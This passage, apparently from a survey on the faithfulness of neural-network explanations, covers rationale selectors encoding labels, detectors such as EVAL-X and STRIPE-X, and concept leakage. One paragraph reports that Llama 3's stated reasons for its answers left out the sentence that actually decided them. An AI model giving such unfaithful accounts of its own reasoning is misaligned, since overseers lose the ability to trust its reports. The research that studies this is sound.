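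Their most useful result is that two gradient methods, applied to the network's last spatial layer, had the highest certification rates but did no better than chance at pointing to the correct picture in a grid. They produced nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. At the pixel level, some gradient methods had the opposite problem, with good pointing scores but almost no certified pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and averages the effects, was among the few methods that did well on both measures.

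Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stable" in a different sense. They call an explanation stable if the model, given only the highlighted features, keeps its prediction when more features are added. In one of their examples, the features chosen by LIME are enough for an image classifier to output "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more changes the output to "coral reef". An explanation has *hard* stability if every addition of up to a certain number of features keeps the prediction the same. *Soft* stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

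Earlier certificates of hard stability required a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over many copies of the input with random parts missing. Heavy smoothing makes the classifier less accurate, and the certificate applies only to the smoothed version. Jin and colleagues instead estimate soft stability by trying random additions. To get within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

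> N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials. An estimate within 0.1, with 90% confidence, takes 150 trials, however many features the input has. But even if the prediction survives all 150, some rare addition could still change it, so an attacker who can choose the addition might succeed where random trials did not.

### When an explanation ought to change

The other reply to Zheng and colleagues is that explanations should change when the model's reasons do. The network computed and used the concept values for the altered 9, so an explanation that left out the change would be more stable but less faithful.

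*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives this reply some support. It examined the internal concepts of ordinary image classifiers before and after attacks, including some that made a classifier label a fire truck as a taxi. The attacks changed how important the concepts were, and strong attacks replaced some concepts with others, so a faithful explanation of those networks would have had to change too. But those attacks were meant to change the classifier's answer, while Zheng and colleagues kept the answer the same.

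The reply works better for the weights than for the concepts. A weight describes how the network behaves, and an engineer can check it against the slope of the output. For f(x) = ‖x‖, the weights change because the slope changes, so the explanation is correct even though it is unstable. With duplicate concepts, the weights can change from (2, 0) to (0, 2) while the slope stays the same, so the new weights don't reflect any change in how the output responds.

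A concept value is also supposed to describe the picture. Adding noise to a 9 doesn't give it the strokes of a 2, so if a concept is supposed to measure those strokes, its new value is wrong even though the network really used it. Accepting the change would keep the explanation's arithmetic correct, but the concept would lose its meaning. For concepts, it is better to make the encoder robust.

An explanation can also fail by staying the same when the model's answer changes. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes an attack that changes the model's answer without visibly altering the image or changing its concept predictions. If the explanation lists only which concepts are present, a user would see the same reasons for two different answers, and the explanation would score as perfectly stable on any test that compares the lists.

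## Does the selected part of the input give the reason or only encode the answer?

In a rationale network, the selector's choice of what to show can carry the answer by itself.

A network that classifies handwritten digits might have a selector that passes only one of an image's 784 pixels to a predictor. The pixels are numbered from 0 in the top left corner. If the selector can recognise digits on its own, it can pass on pixel 3 for a three and pixel 7 for a seven. These pixels lie in the top margin, which is black in practically every image, so their values don't help identify the digit. But the predictor also receives the pixel's position, and in training it learns that pixel 3 goes with the label "three". The system classifies very well, but the black pixel it gives as its explanation for a three only encodes the selector's answer.

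This is label encoding, the same fault that Al-Shedivat and colleagues described in contextual explanation networks, where the coefficients encoded the answer. The code works only if the predictor can distinguish a visible black pixel from a hidden one. Many designs make this easy by giving hidden pixels a value that no real pixel has.

### Why one feature can be enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that ordinary training can reward this behaviour. They studied designs that train a selector and a predictor together, including L2X and INVASE, which have much the same structure as the rationale network of Lei and colleagues. Training maximises the average of

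> log(probability given to the correct label) − λ × (cost of the features shown)

Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that each extra feature shown increases the penalty. Under these conditions, the system with the best possible score never shows more than one feature.

The proof counts the messages the selector can send by showing a single pixel or none. With 784 pixels, there are 785 such messages, and ten digits need only ten. A system that gives each digit its own message can predict perfectly. A system that shows more pixels can at best match that accuracy, and it incurs a larger penalty for the pixels it shows.

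Another lemma covers labels that remain uncertain even when the whole input is known. Each message can then stand for a list of class probabilities, such as 70% "three" and 30% "eight". Selecting up to two pixels gives 307,721 possible messages, enough to convey small differences in probability even if the predictor ignores the pixels' values.

Training may not reach the best possible solution, which the lemmas describe, but L2X came close. It classified 96.0% of MNIST digits correctly when limited to one pixel per image.

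### Features that decide which rule applies

The second lemma concerns a fault that is harder to notice. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which other evidence is useful. Images of the heart are informative if troponin is abnormal, but if it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful.

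A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the appropriate image. The predictor can infer from the type of image which rule applies, so adding the troponin result would not improve the prediction. Training penalises each extra feature and therefore favours leaving the result out. By the lemma, the same holds for any task in which some features determine which others matter, provided that each case relies on a different set.

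Unlike the black dot, the image in this example is real evidence, so a doctor might find the explanation sensible. But the doctor would not learn that the choice of image and part of the prediction depended on a blood test.

To test the lemma, Jethani and colleagues used three artificial datasets with 11 features. As in the Hide&Seek data, the sign of one feature decided which of the others mattered. In theory, L2X and INVASE should never have selected the deciding feature, but L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. They attribute the difference to incomplete training and to L2X selecting a fixed number of features, which can leave room for an extra one.

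### A judge that can't learn the code

Training a new network to predict the label from the selections does not reveal that a selector is only encoding the answer. The new network's training data pairs pixel 3 with the label "three" thousands of times, so the network learns the same code.

Jethani and colleagues therefore train a judge, called EVAL-X, on random subsets of each input. For images, they hide each pixel with probability one half, whatever the image shows. The pattern of hidden pixels is then unrelated to the label, so the judge can learn only from the values of the visible pixels. After training, they give it the parts of the input that a selector chose and count how often it predicts the correct label.

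The table compares each system's own accuracy with the judge's accuracy on the same selections. The X-ray task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones, and the data had about equal numbers of each. BASE-X is a control that shares most of REAL-X's training procedure but trains its selector and predictor together.

| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank |
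|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |

L2X's selections were little more useful than a guess among ten digits. The tuning rule contributed to this result. Each method used the setting that showed the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of a network given all the features. This rule favours settings in which the selection encodes the answer, since a code preserves accuracy with very few pixels.

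On the X-rays, the judge did barely better than chance with three of the four methods. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays, shown in random order, by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis, and almost always put REAL-X first. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, and REAL-X's selections lay around the margins of the heart.

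EVAL-X has a practical weakness with images. Randomly hiding half the pixels during training leaves about 392 visible, and almost never fewer than 350, so EVAL-X is effectively never trained on an image with a single visible pixel. In theory, a perfectly trained model would handle every subset of pixels correctly. Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data by training 2,048 models, one for each subset of the 11 features, and found that EVAL-X scored the selections only slightly too low. An image has vastly more subsets, so this result is weak evidence that EVAL-X scores the digit images accurately. L2X's collapse is still convincing, because one pixel's value could not identify a digit 96% of the time, whichever model made the prediction, but smaller gaps between methods call for more caution.

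### How REAL-X avoids the code

REAL-X trains its predictor the same way as the judge, using only random subsets of features. The selector then learns to choose a small set of features from which this predictor gives the correct label. Because the predictor never learns from the selector's choices, it cannot learn to read the label from a code in those choices. An engineer can even finish training the predictor before starting on the selector.

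On the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, but 2.6% to 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE.

REAL-X's high EVAL-X scores are less impressive than they look, because its selector was trained against a predictor that is nearly a copy of EVAL-X. The radiologists' ranking is more independent evidence, although it measures how plausible the selections are. REAL-X and BASE-X train the selector and penalise extra features in the same way, so the difference between 56.9% and 86.7% on the digits probably comes from separating the predictor's training from the selector's.

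Jethani and colleagues say that generated linear weights can also encode the target. Graph networks can have the same problem, as can named concepts that carry hidden information.

### Collusion in text

In text, a code can consist of ordinary words or punctuation. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that keeps only the first word of a review when the label is negative and only the last word when it is positive. This one-word rationale is enough for a perfect prediction. The selector could also keep a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Researchers call this degeneration, or collusion between the selector and the predictor.

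Real networks show milder versions of this problem. One review described a beer as cloudy, washed out and "like swamp water". The design of Lei and colleagues kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two uses of "no". Yu and colleagues tried giving the selector a label that another classifier had predicted from the full text. The selector then kept ". looks" and the same two uses of "no". They had expected this change to make collusion easier, because the selector no longer has to predict the answer before encoding it.

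Their remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the words left out. Training penalises the selector unless the complement predictor does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. If the selector keeps only a comma, the complement predictor can still predict the label from the insults about swamp water, so the selector is penalised. With this addition, the rationale for the beer became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

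Yu and colleagues prove that a selection achieves the best possible training score if it is short, is sufficient for the prediction and leaves little useful information in the rest of the input. But the theorem does not rule out a selection that meets all three conditions and also encodes the answer.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could happen. The selector keeps all the relevant words and adds a cue, such as the first word of the review for a positive label or the first two for a negative one. The remaining words contain nothing useful to the complement predictor, while the main predictor uses only the cue. The relevant words make the explanation look much more reasonable without affecting the prediction.

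They also construct a system whose fault no reader would see:

1. An opaque classifier reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative.
2. A selector keeps the three most positive words if the decision was positive, or the three most negative words if it was negative.
3. A predictor learns to reproduce the decision from those three words.

An engineer could train a single network to imitate the first two steps, which would produce an ordinary rationale network. Its explanations would consist of sensible words such as "delightful" or "tedious", but these would only indicate the decision that the opaque classifier makes. If a review contained both positive and negative words, the explanation wouldn't show why the positive ones outweighed the negative ones.

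Zheng, Booth and colleagues therefore argue that a rationale explains little unless people also understand how the selector chose it. They compare a rationale to the features that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. These features also determine the prediction, and similar images tend to have similar features, but few people would call them an explanation, because an opaque network produced them.

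They then tested how well people could understand two trained selectors. They replaced single words in film review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "writer" with "author", and kept the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for the other, usually by a single word. In the first, more accurate model, over 70% of the changes were to words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of the model's choices and then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

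These results support the claim that the selectors are hard to understand. They don't show that either selector encoded the label, since a selector could switch between two equally good words without encoding the label.

The disguised system also poses a problem for EVAL-X. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a similar system for film reviews. They counted how often each word appeared in positive and in negative reviews. For each new review, they displayed the ten words most typical of the label a model had predicted, using no other information about the model to choose them. EVAL-X predicted the correct label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with the model's own accuracy of 92.5%, and with 100 words it matched the model. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so the explanations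 passed.

The judge was partly right, because the words do support the label. EVAL-X measures whether the displayed values are evidence for the answer, but it can't establish that the model used those words to reach its answer.

### Codes that training creates by accident

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a predictor can learn meaningless patterns even from a selector that isn't trained to help it. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for useful words, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, scored about 58% on the same fragments, not far above chance for two classes.

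They conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned accidental patterns. A full stop may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a particular selector may happen to keep it more often in positive ones. The predictor then treats the full stop as a positive sign, which rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews, until the full stop encodes the positive label. In one of their examples, a trained rationale network selected a single full stop as the explanation for a positive rating of a beer's appearance.

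The experiment is weaker evidence of a code than the 95% makes it seem. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it had probably memorised fragments of the training set, whereas L2X's code also worked on digits outside the training set. The 58% may also be too low, because the second predictor was trained on complete reviews rather than scattered words. The experiment does show that a predictor can reach high training accuracy with nearly useless rationales, and the selector is trained using that accuracy as feedback.

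The remedy adds an attacker, a third network that picks text from the same review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative one. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 output on whatever the attacker picked, so the full stop no longer signals a positive review.

The attacker may pick real evidence, since many positive reviews contain a complaint, and this could teach the predictor to ignore complaints. Liu and colleagues answer that real praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, the predictor is trained on the same praise equally often with a target of 1, from the selector, and a target of 0.5, from the attacker. Its output then settles at 0.75, which still favours the correct class.

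In all nine comparisons on beer reviews, the remedy matched the words that people had marked better than the basic rationale network did. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which combine the share of chosen words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the network chose. FR is an earlier remedy in which the selector and the predictor share an encoder.

| Task, with about 10% of words kept | Basic network | Basic network with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
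|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |

Attacks usually succeeded against the basic network, but with the remedy their success rate fell to about 50%. This is good evidence that the predictor had stopped relying on patterns these attacks could detect, though another kind of attack might detect others. The F1 scores measure plausibility. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be due to luck. Even with the remedy, the best hotel service score was below 50.

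Larger pretrained models made the problem worse. When Yuan, Hu and colleagues replaced the small recurrent network in the basic design with BERT, a pretrained language model, the F1 score for beer aroma fell from 41.8 to 32.0. They also found that in 12.4% of reviews under their strictest definition, and 69.75% under their loosest, the prediction was correct although the rationale was mostly wrong and full of punctuation and function words. The strict figure is more informative because any natural phrase contains some function words.

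They trace the problem to BERT mixing each word with its context, layer after layer, until the representations of all the words in a sentence look alike. The selector then has trouble distinguishing "pleasant" from "the". Their design builds the selector from BERT's earlier layers and prunes irrelevant words along the way, which raised F1 by up to 17 points over previous methods with pretrained models.

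### A formal definition of encoding

The examples so far rely on a sense that a black pixel or a comma can't be the reason. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, replace this intuition with a condition on probabilities. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

> P(label | values shown, and the selector chose these features) ≠ P(label | values shown)

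For the black pixel, the probability of "three" is about 10% on the right, because the pixel is black for every digit, and close to 100% on the left. The difference is the information the choice carries. When the two sides are equal, a reader who sees only the displayed values can predict the label as well as someone who also knows how the selector works. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get".

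The definition covers three kinds of encoding that earlier papers had described separately:

- In position-based encoding, the displayed features are irrelevant. A selector might show a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't.
- In prediction-based encoding, the selector works out the answer from one part of the input and shows another part that suggests the same answer. It might read that a film was "not great" but show the word "terrible", which described the reviewer's day.
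- In marginal encoding, the selector hides the feature that decides which rule applies, like troponin.

An explanation can be non-encoding and still be useless. A selector that always shows the same corner pixel encodes nothing, since its choice never varies. A good score must therefore reward informative values as well as penalise encoding.

Puli and colleagues use a small example to show why EVAL-X doesn't fully achieve this. Let a, b and c be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. With probability 0.9, the label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. A selector that may show only one coin reads c and then shows whichever of a and b the label depends on.

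Suppose the explanation shows a = 1. A reader who knows only this value should assign label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). A reader who also knows how the selector works can infer from the choice of a that c is 1 and raise the probability to 0.9, so the explanation encodes information about the label beyond the value it shows.

One version of the EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the correct label's probability given the values alone. Scores closer to zero are better. This selector scores 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44. The table compares it with three selectors that do not encode the answer.

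| Coins shown | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, whichever matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| c, together with whichever of a and b matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X gives its highest score to an explanation that reveals everything relevant. Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general and call EVAL-X a *weak* detector, meaning that an encoding explanation never gets the top score. But if the selector may show only one coin, no explanation can reach the top score, and the encoding explanation scores highest. A *strong* detector would rank every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. Puli and colleagues also prove that two tests that measure how well the label can be predicted without the selected features are not even weak detectors. In the example, removing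 the coin that matters leaves no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the top score.

The same weakness affects REAL-X, whose selector trains on nearly the same objective as EVAL-X. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in simulated data, its choices matched marginal encoding on at least 80% of inputs. They matched on every input in a cat-and-dog image task, where a coloured patch decided which of two pictures set the label. REAL-X prevents arbitrary codes such as the black pixel, but under a tight limit it can still leave out a deciding feature such as the coloured patch.

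Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

> STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice gives about the label, beyond the values shown)

In the coin example, this information is about 0.10, so α = 20 lowers the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to −2.48. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes STRIPE-X a strong detector. In the cat and dog task, the three encoding explanations scored between −5.95 and −0.87, while an explanation that always showed the same patch scored −0.61.

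The proof assumes that the probabilities are known. In practice, other networks have to estimate them, and α multiplies their errors. With α = 20, an error of 0.02 in the estimated information shifts the score by 0.4, which is more than the difference between −0.87 and −0.61. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They used α = 20 throughout because it separated the cases in which they already knew the answer.

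They also applied the score to written explanations from Llama 3, a language model released in 2024. Each short review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They prompted the model to list every word it had based its selection on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the score for a guess between two labels. The model evidently used the closing sentence, but a reader of the explanation would conclude that only the adjective mattered.

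### Is the explanation still faithful to the predictor?

Defenders of rationale networks can reply that their guarantee covered only the predictor, so strange behavior by the selector does not violate it.

This is correct as a statement about the predictor, and it has some value. Liu and colleagues call it a "certification of exclusion" for the dropped words. But the user receives a prediction from the whole system. In the digit example, the selector did all the recognising and the predictor only looked up a position, so an explanation that is faithful to the lookup leaves out the part of the system that classified the image.

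The explanation also misleads people about the predictor. A person who sees a highlighted pixel or word assumes that its content mattered. A complete account would be that the predictor output "three" because the selector chose pixel 3, but that doesn't explain why the selector chose it. Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue more generally that defenders already accept that the predictor may be opaque, so if the selector is opaque too, people can't understand any part of the system.

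This problem matters most when someone treats an input's absence from the explanation as evidence that it didn't affect the decision. Suppose a lender's network explains each decision with one item from the application, and an auditor wants to know whether postcodes influence the outcome. The selector, which has access to the whole form, passes on the applicant's income for some postcodes and savings for others. The predictor has learned to refuse the application whenever it is given the income figure and approve it otherwise. The postcode therefore decides every case, even though it never appears in an explanation or reaches the predictor.

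The reply is much stronger for a predictor trained only on random selections, as in REAL-X. Such a predictor can't have learned to infer the answer from which features the selector chose, so its output depends on the values it receives. An auditor would still need to examine the selector, which may have chosen those values based on a feature it didn't show.

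## Do the named concepts cause the output?

When a network classifies a scan as malignant and lists "irregular outline" as the main reason, a doctor may interpret this in three ways. The first is that the number labelled "irregular outline" affects the output, so editing the number would change the score. The second is that the outline itself affects the output, so the same scan with a smoother outline would get a lower score. The third is that irregular outlines are related to cancer. A built-in explanation guarantees at most that the number affects the output. Doctors usually want to know whether the outline does, and medical researchers want to know whether irregular outlines are related to cancer.

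### Deleting a concept's contribution

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether the relevance scores matter by setting each concept's score to zero in turn and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They then calculated the correlation between these falls and the relevance scores. They ran the test on several tabular datasets, where they compared SENN with LIME and SHAP, and on handwritten digits with learned concepts. They consider deletion more reliable in SENN than in other networks because setting a score to zero removes that concept from the sum, whereas removing a pixel from an ordinary network's input means replacing it with black or an average value.

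The clean sum also makes the test hard to fail. Deleting concept i changes the class score by

> f(x) − [f(x) − θ(x)ᵢh(x)ᵢ] = θ(x)ᵢh(x)ᵢ

The drop in the score when a concept is deleted equals that concept's contribution, whatever the network has learned. In the scan example, with the standard logistic conversion of scores, deleting the outline lowers the probability of "malignant" from 75% to 38%, and deleting the texture raises it to 83%. But contributions computed from the rival weights (−3, 7), which reverse the roles of the two features, would match the effects of deletion just as exactly. The same is true of the network that puts its whole answer into the weight of a concept that always equals 1, since deleting that concept removes the whole score.

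The correlation can also be imperfect for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Deleting a concept with a value of 0 causes no drop in the predicted class's probability, even if the concept's relevance score is 10. With ten classes, deleting a concept also removes its contributions to the other nine class scores, which changes the predicted class's probability.

Deletion is more informative for post-hoc methods, which can misrepresent the model. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) studied methods that look for concepts inside a trained classifier. They took images that the classifier had labelled correctly and replaced its activations with versions rebuilt from the discovered concepts. With one earlier method, only 40% of the train images kept the right label. SENN can't have this gap between concepts and predictions, because it uses the concepts to make its predictions.

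Deleting a concept's term also leaves all the earlier computation unchanged. In a model for loan applications, setting the weight of "income" to zero removes the income term, but income still influences the other weights.

### Concepts that carry unnamed information

Researchers can try to pin down what a concept means by labelling it, as in concept bottleneck models. One part of such a model predicts the labelled concepts, and another, the label predictor, uses them to predict the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits the label predictor to the true concept labels. Sequential training fits the concept part first, then the label predictor to its outputs. Joint training adjusts both parts together.

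Concept values are usually probabilities, so a value can carry information beyond what the concept's name describes. This is called concept leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of telling cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the presence of fur and a tail can't separate them. But joint training may produce a network that outputs, say, 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail when the picture shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog. Both concept predictions are still correct, but the label predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two numbers.

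Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the answer Y if

> I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the network's value for the concept and C is the true label. In the cat and dog example, the true label for "fur" reveals nothing about the animal, while the network's value reveals it completely.

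Early experiments showed that a single concept's value can carry information beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one concept at a time. With joint training, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a predictor given the true value of the same concept. The joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, hardly better than with one, so the single number must have carried most of the model's estimate of the grade, whichever concept it was supposed to represent. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those from the true concept.

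Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage with sequential training too, although the previous result had seemed to implicate joint training. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and accuracy should have been only 50%, but the model reached 69%. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a tiny probability of "4" carries information about the digit's shape.

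They then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. Each random concept divided the images into two groups according to a random weighted sum of the pixels. The table shows how well a label predictor could tell odd from even, using either the true yes-or-no values ("hard" concepts) or the probabilities that a network predicted for them ("soft" concepts).

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
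|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network reached 99% directly from the pixels. High accuracy through a concept layer is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task. Hard concept values limit the leakage, but enough of them together still contain a good deal of information about the image.

Leakage gets worse when the concept list leaves out something important. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. Predicting from those two alone can give an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values partly revealed the missing quantity. Adding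 a spare, unlabelled number to hold the missing information didn't stop the named concepts from leaking it, and the spare number did not reliably encode the third quantity.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still lists leakage among the five main limitations of models with labelled concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a remedy that adds a component to predict each internal representation from its concept alone. When "fur" is present, its representation should then have the same typical value for a cat as for a dog.

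Labels can also tie a concept to the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of an image affected each concept in a model that identifies bird species. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that such maps may not suit these models. But the result is unsurprising, because the standard version of this dataset gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. A network that recognises a raven by its beak can output "black wings" without using the wings, so recolouring the wings might not change that output.

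### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A network trained without concept labels, as SENN is, may learn different concepts from the ones people intend. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines when correct answers are enough to rule this out.

In the paper's main example, a network sees two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but a network that records only whether each digit is odd will also get every answer right. Changing a 3 to a 7 would leave that network's concepts unchanged, which would surprise a reader who took them for digits. The paper calls such a solution a reasoning shortcut. With digits limited to 0 to 4, it counts 64 shortcuts if the engineer supplies the rule for combining the concepts, and about 100,000 if the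 network has to learn the rule as well.

They also prove that a model must learn the right concepts under certain conditions. Suppose that each input determines its true concepts and that the true concepts determine the answer. If the task also allows no shortcut that maps each combination of true concepts to one fixed combination of learned ones, every model that fits the training data perfectly has the right concepts, apart from their order and names. The proof also assumes that the label predictor never does better by mixing two combinations of concepts than by using one. Whether the concepts can be identified therefore depends heavily on the task. Predicting the sum of two digits allows no shortcuts, while predicting whether the sum is odd allows a great many.

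SENN does not meet all the assumptions, but its results followed the same pattern. When it had to predict the sum, its F1 score was 0.97 for the answers and 0.80 for the concepts. When it had to predict only whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.99 for the answers and 0.49 for the concepts. Measuring only the accuracy of its answers would not have revealed that its concepts were much worse on the second task.

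Labelling the concepts helped only partly. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on pairs of digits that were both odd, both even, or odd followed by even, then tested it on pairs that were even followed by odd. Without concept labels, the F1 score for the answers was 0.01. A rule such as "subtract the second digit's oddness from the first's" would explain this, since it fits all the training pairs and fails on the new ones. With every concept labelled, the score was only 0.40. It rose to 0.97 when the researchers also trained the label predictor directly on the true concepts and their answers.

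### Correcting a concept and rerunning the prediction

Researchers can test concept bottleneck models much as a doctor might use them. A person notices that the model has missed a bone spur, sets "bone spurs" to 1, and reruns the label predictor. If the model uses the concept as its name suggests, corrections should on average improve the model's predictions.

Havasi and colleagues found that the named concepts often don't cause the output. They tested models that predict bird species from 112 concepts, and models that predict a hospital warning score from 22. Correcting the predicted concepts helped the models with independent training or hard (0 or 1) concepts. It quickly made the sequential and joint models worse, and these models still gave wrong answers when every concept was correct. Changing a predicted value from 0.98 to 1 erases any extra information encoded in the 0.98.

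One of their joint models, trained with little weight on the concepts, named the species correctly for 82.1% of the birds but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them. Getting all 112 right is a strict standard, since a model with independent errors and 99% accuracy on each concept would meet it only about a third of the time. Still, their own design got every concept right for 81.4% of the birds and the species right for 81.7%. It uses hard concepts and predicts them one after another, so each prediction can take account of the earlier ones.

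A failed correction is good evidence of leakage, but a successful one is harder to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary classifier for bird species and picked 22 of its internal numbers. During training, the procedure overwrote these with the true values of 22 concepts and penalised wrong answers:

> L_int = average prediction error when every concept has its true value

Training did not reward the network for predicting the concepts itself, but corrections still improved its answers. The 22 numbers also came to track the concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of about 0.81. The improvement after corrections therefore shows that the label predictor responds sensibly when a person supplies the concept, but not that the network detects the concept well or that its uncorrected prediction relied on it.

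Espinosa Zarlenga views leakage more favourably, concluding that it can be harmless and even necessary. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a strict model will be inaccurate. Leakage is "benign" if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. In the paper's comparison, a strict model that used 22 bird concepts named 47.6% of species correctly. A leaky model that added 500 unnamed numbers to these concepts and was trained with L_int named 73.3% correctly, predicted the concepts about equally well, and benefited more from corrections.

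The paper also compares the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and strict models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as strong evidence that both models use the concepts similarly. But 500 small weights together can easily outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that the unnamed numbers contributed a lot to the predictions.

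Which model is better depends on what the explanation is for. The strict model predicts poorly but explains its predictions almost completely, while the leaky model predicts much better but explains its predictions only partly. A birdwatcher would reasonably choose the leaky model. An auditor who needs to show that a decision did *not* depend on certain information can't rely on it, because that information could be anywhere in the 500 unnamed numbers.

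### Which variable helps to predict which

A network that uses its concepts exactly as named may still have learned a coincidence. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) uses SENN's weights to study one kind of relationship in the data, Granger causality. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" another if its past values help predict the other's future values, given the past of all the series in the model.

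They apply SENN's weighted sum to the past. If xₜ is the list of all variables at time t, the model predicts it as

> xₜ = Ψ₁(xₜ₋₁)·xₜ₋₁ + … + Ψ_K(xₜ₋K)·xₜ₋K + noise

Each Ψ is a neural network that outputs a table of weights, with one weight for each variable's influence on each other variable. Training favours small weights. It also favours weights that change slowly over time, which replaces SENN's gradient penalty. The concepts are measurements, so there is no doubt about what they mean.

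To decide which links are real, the method measures the typical size of each weight over time. It also trains a second model on the data in reverse order, where real influences should point the other way. It then picks the cut-off at which the two models agree best.

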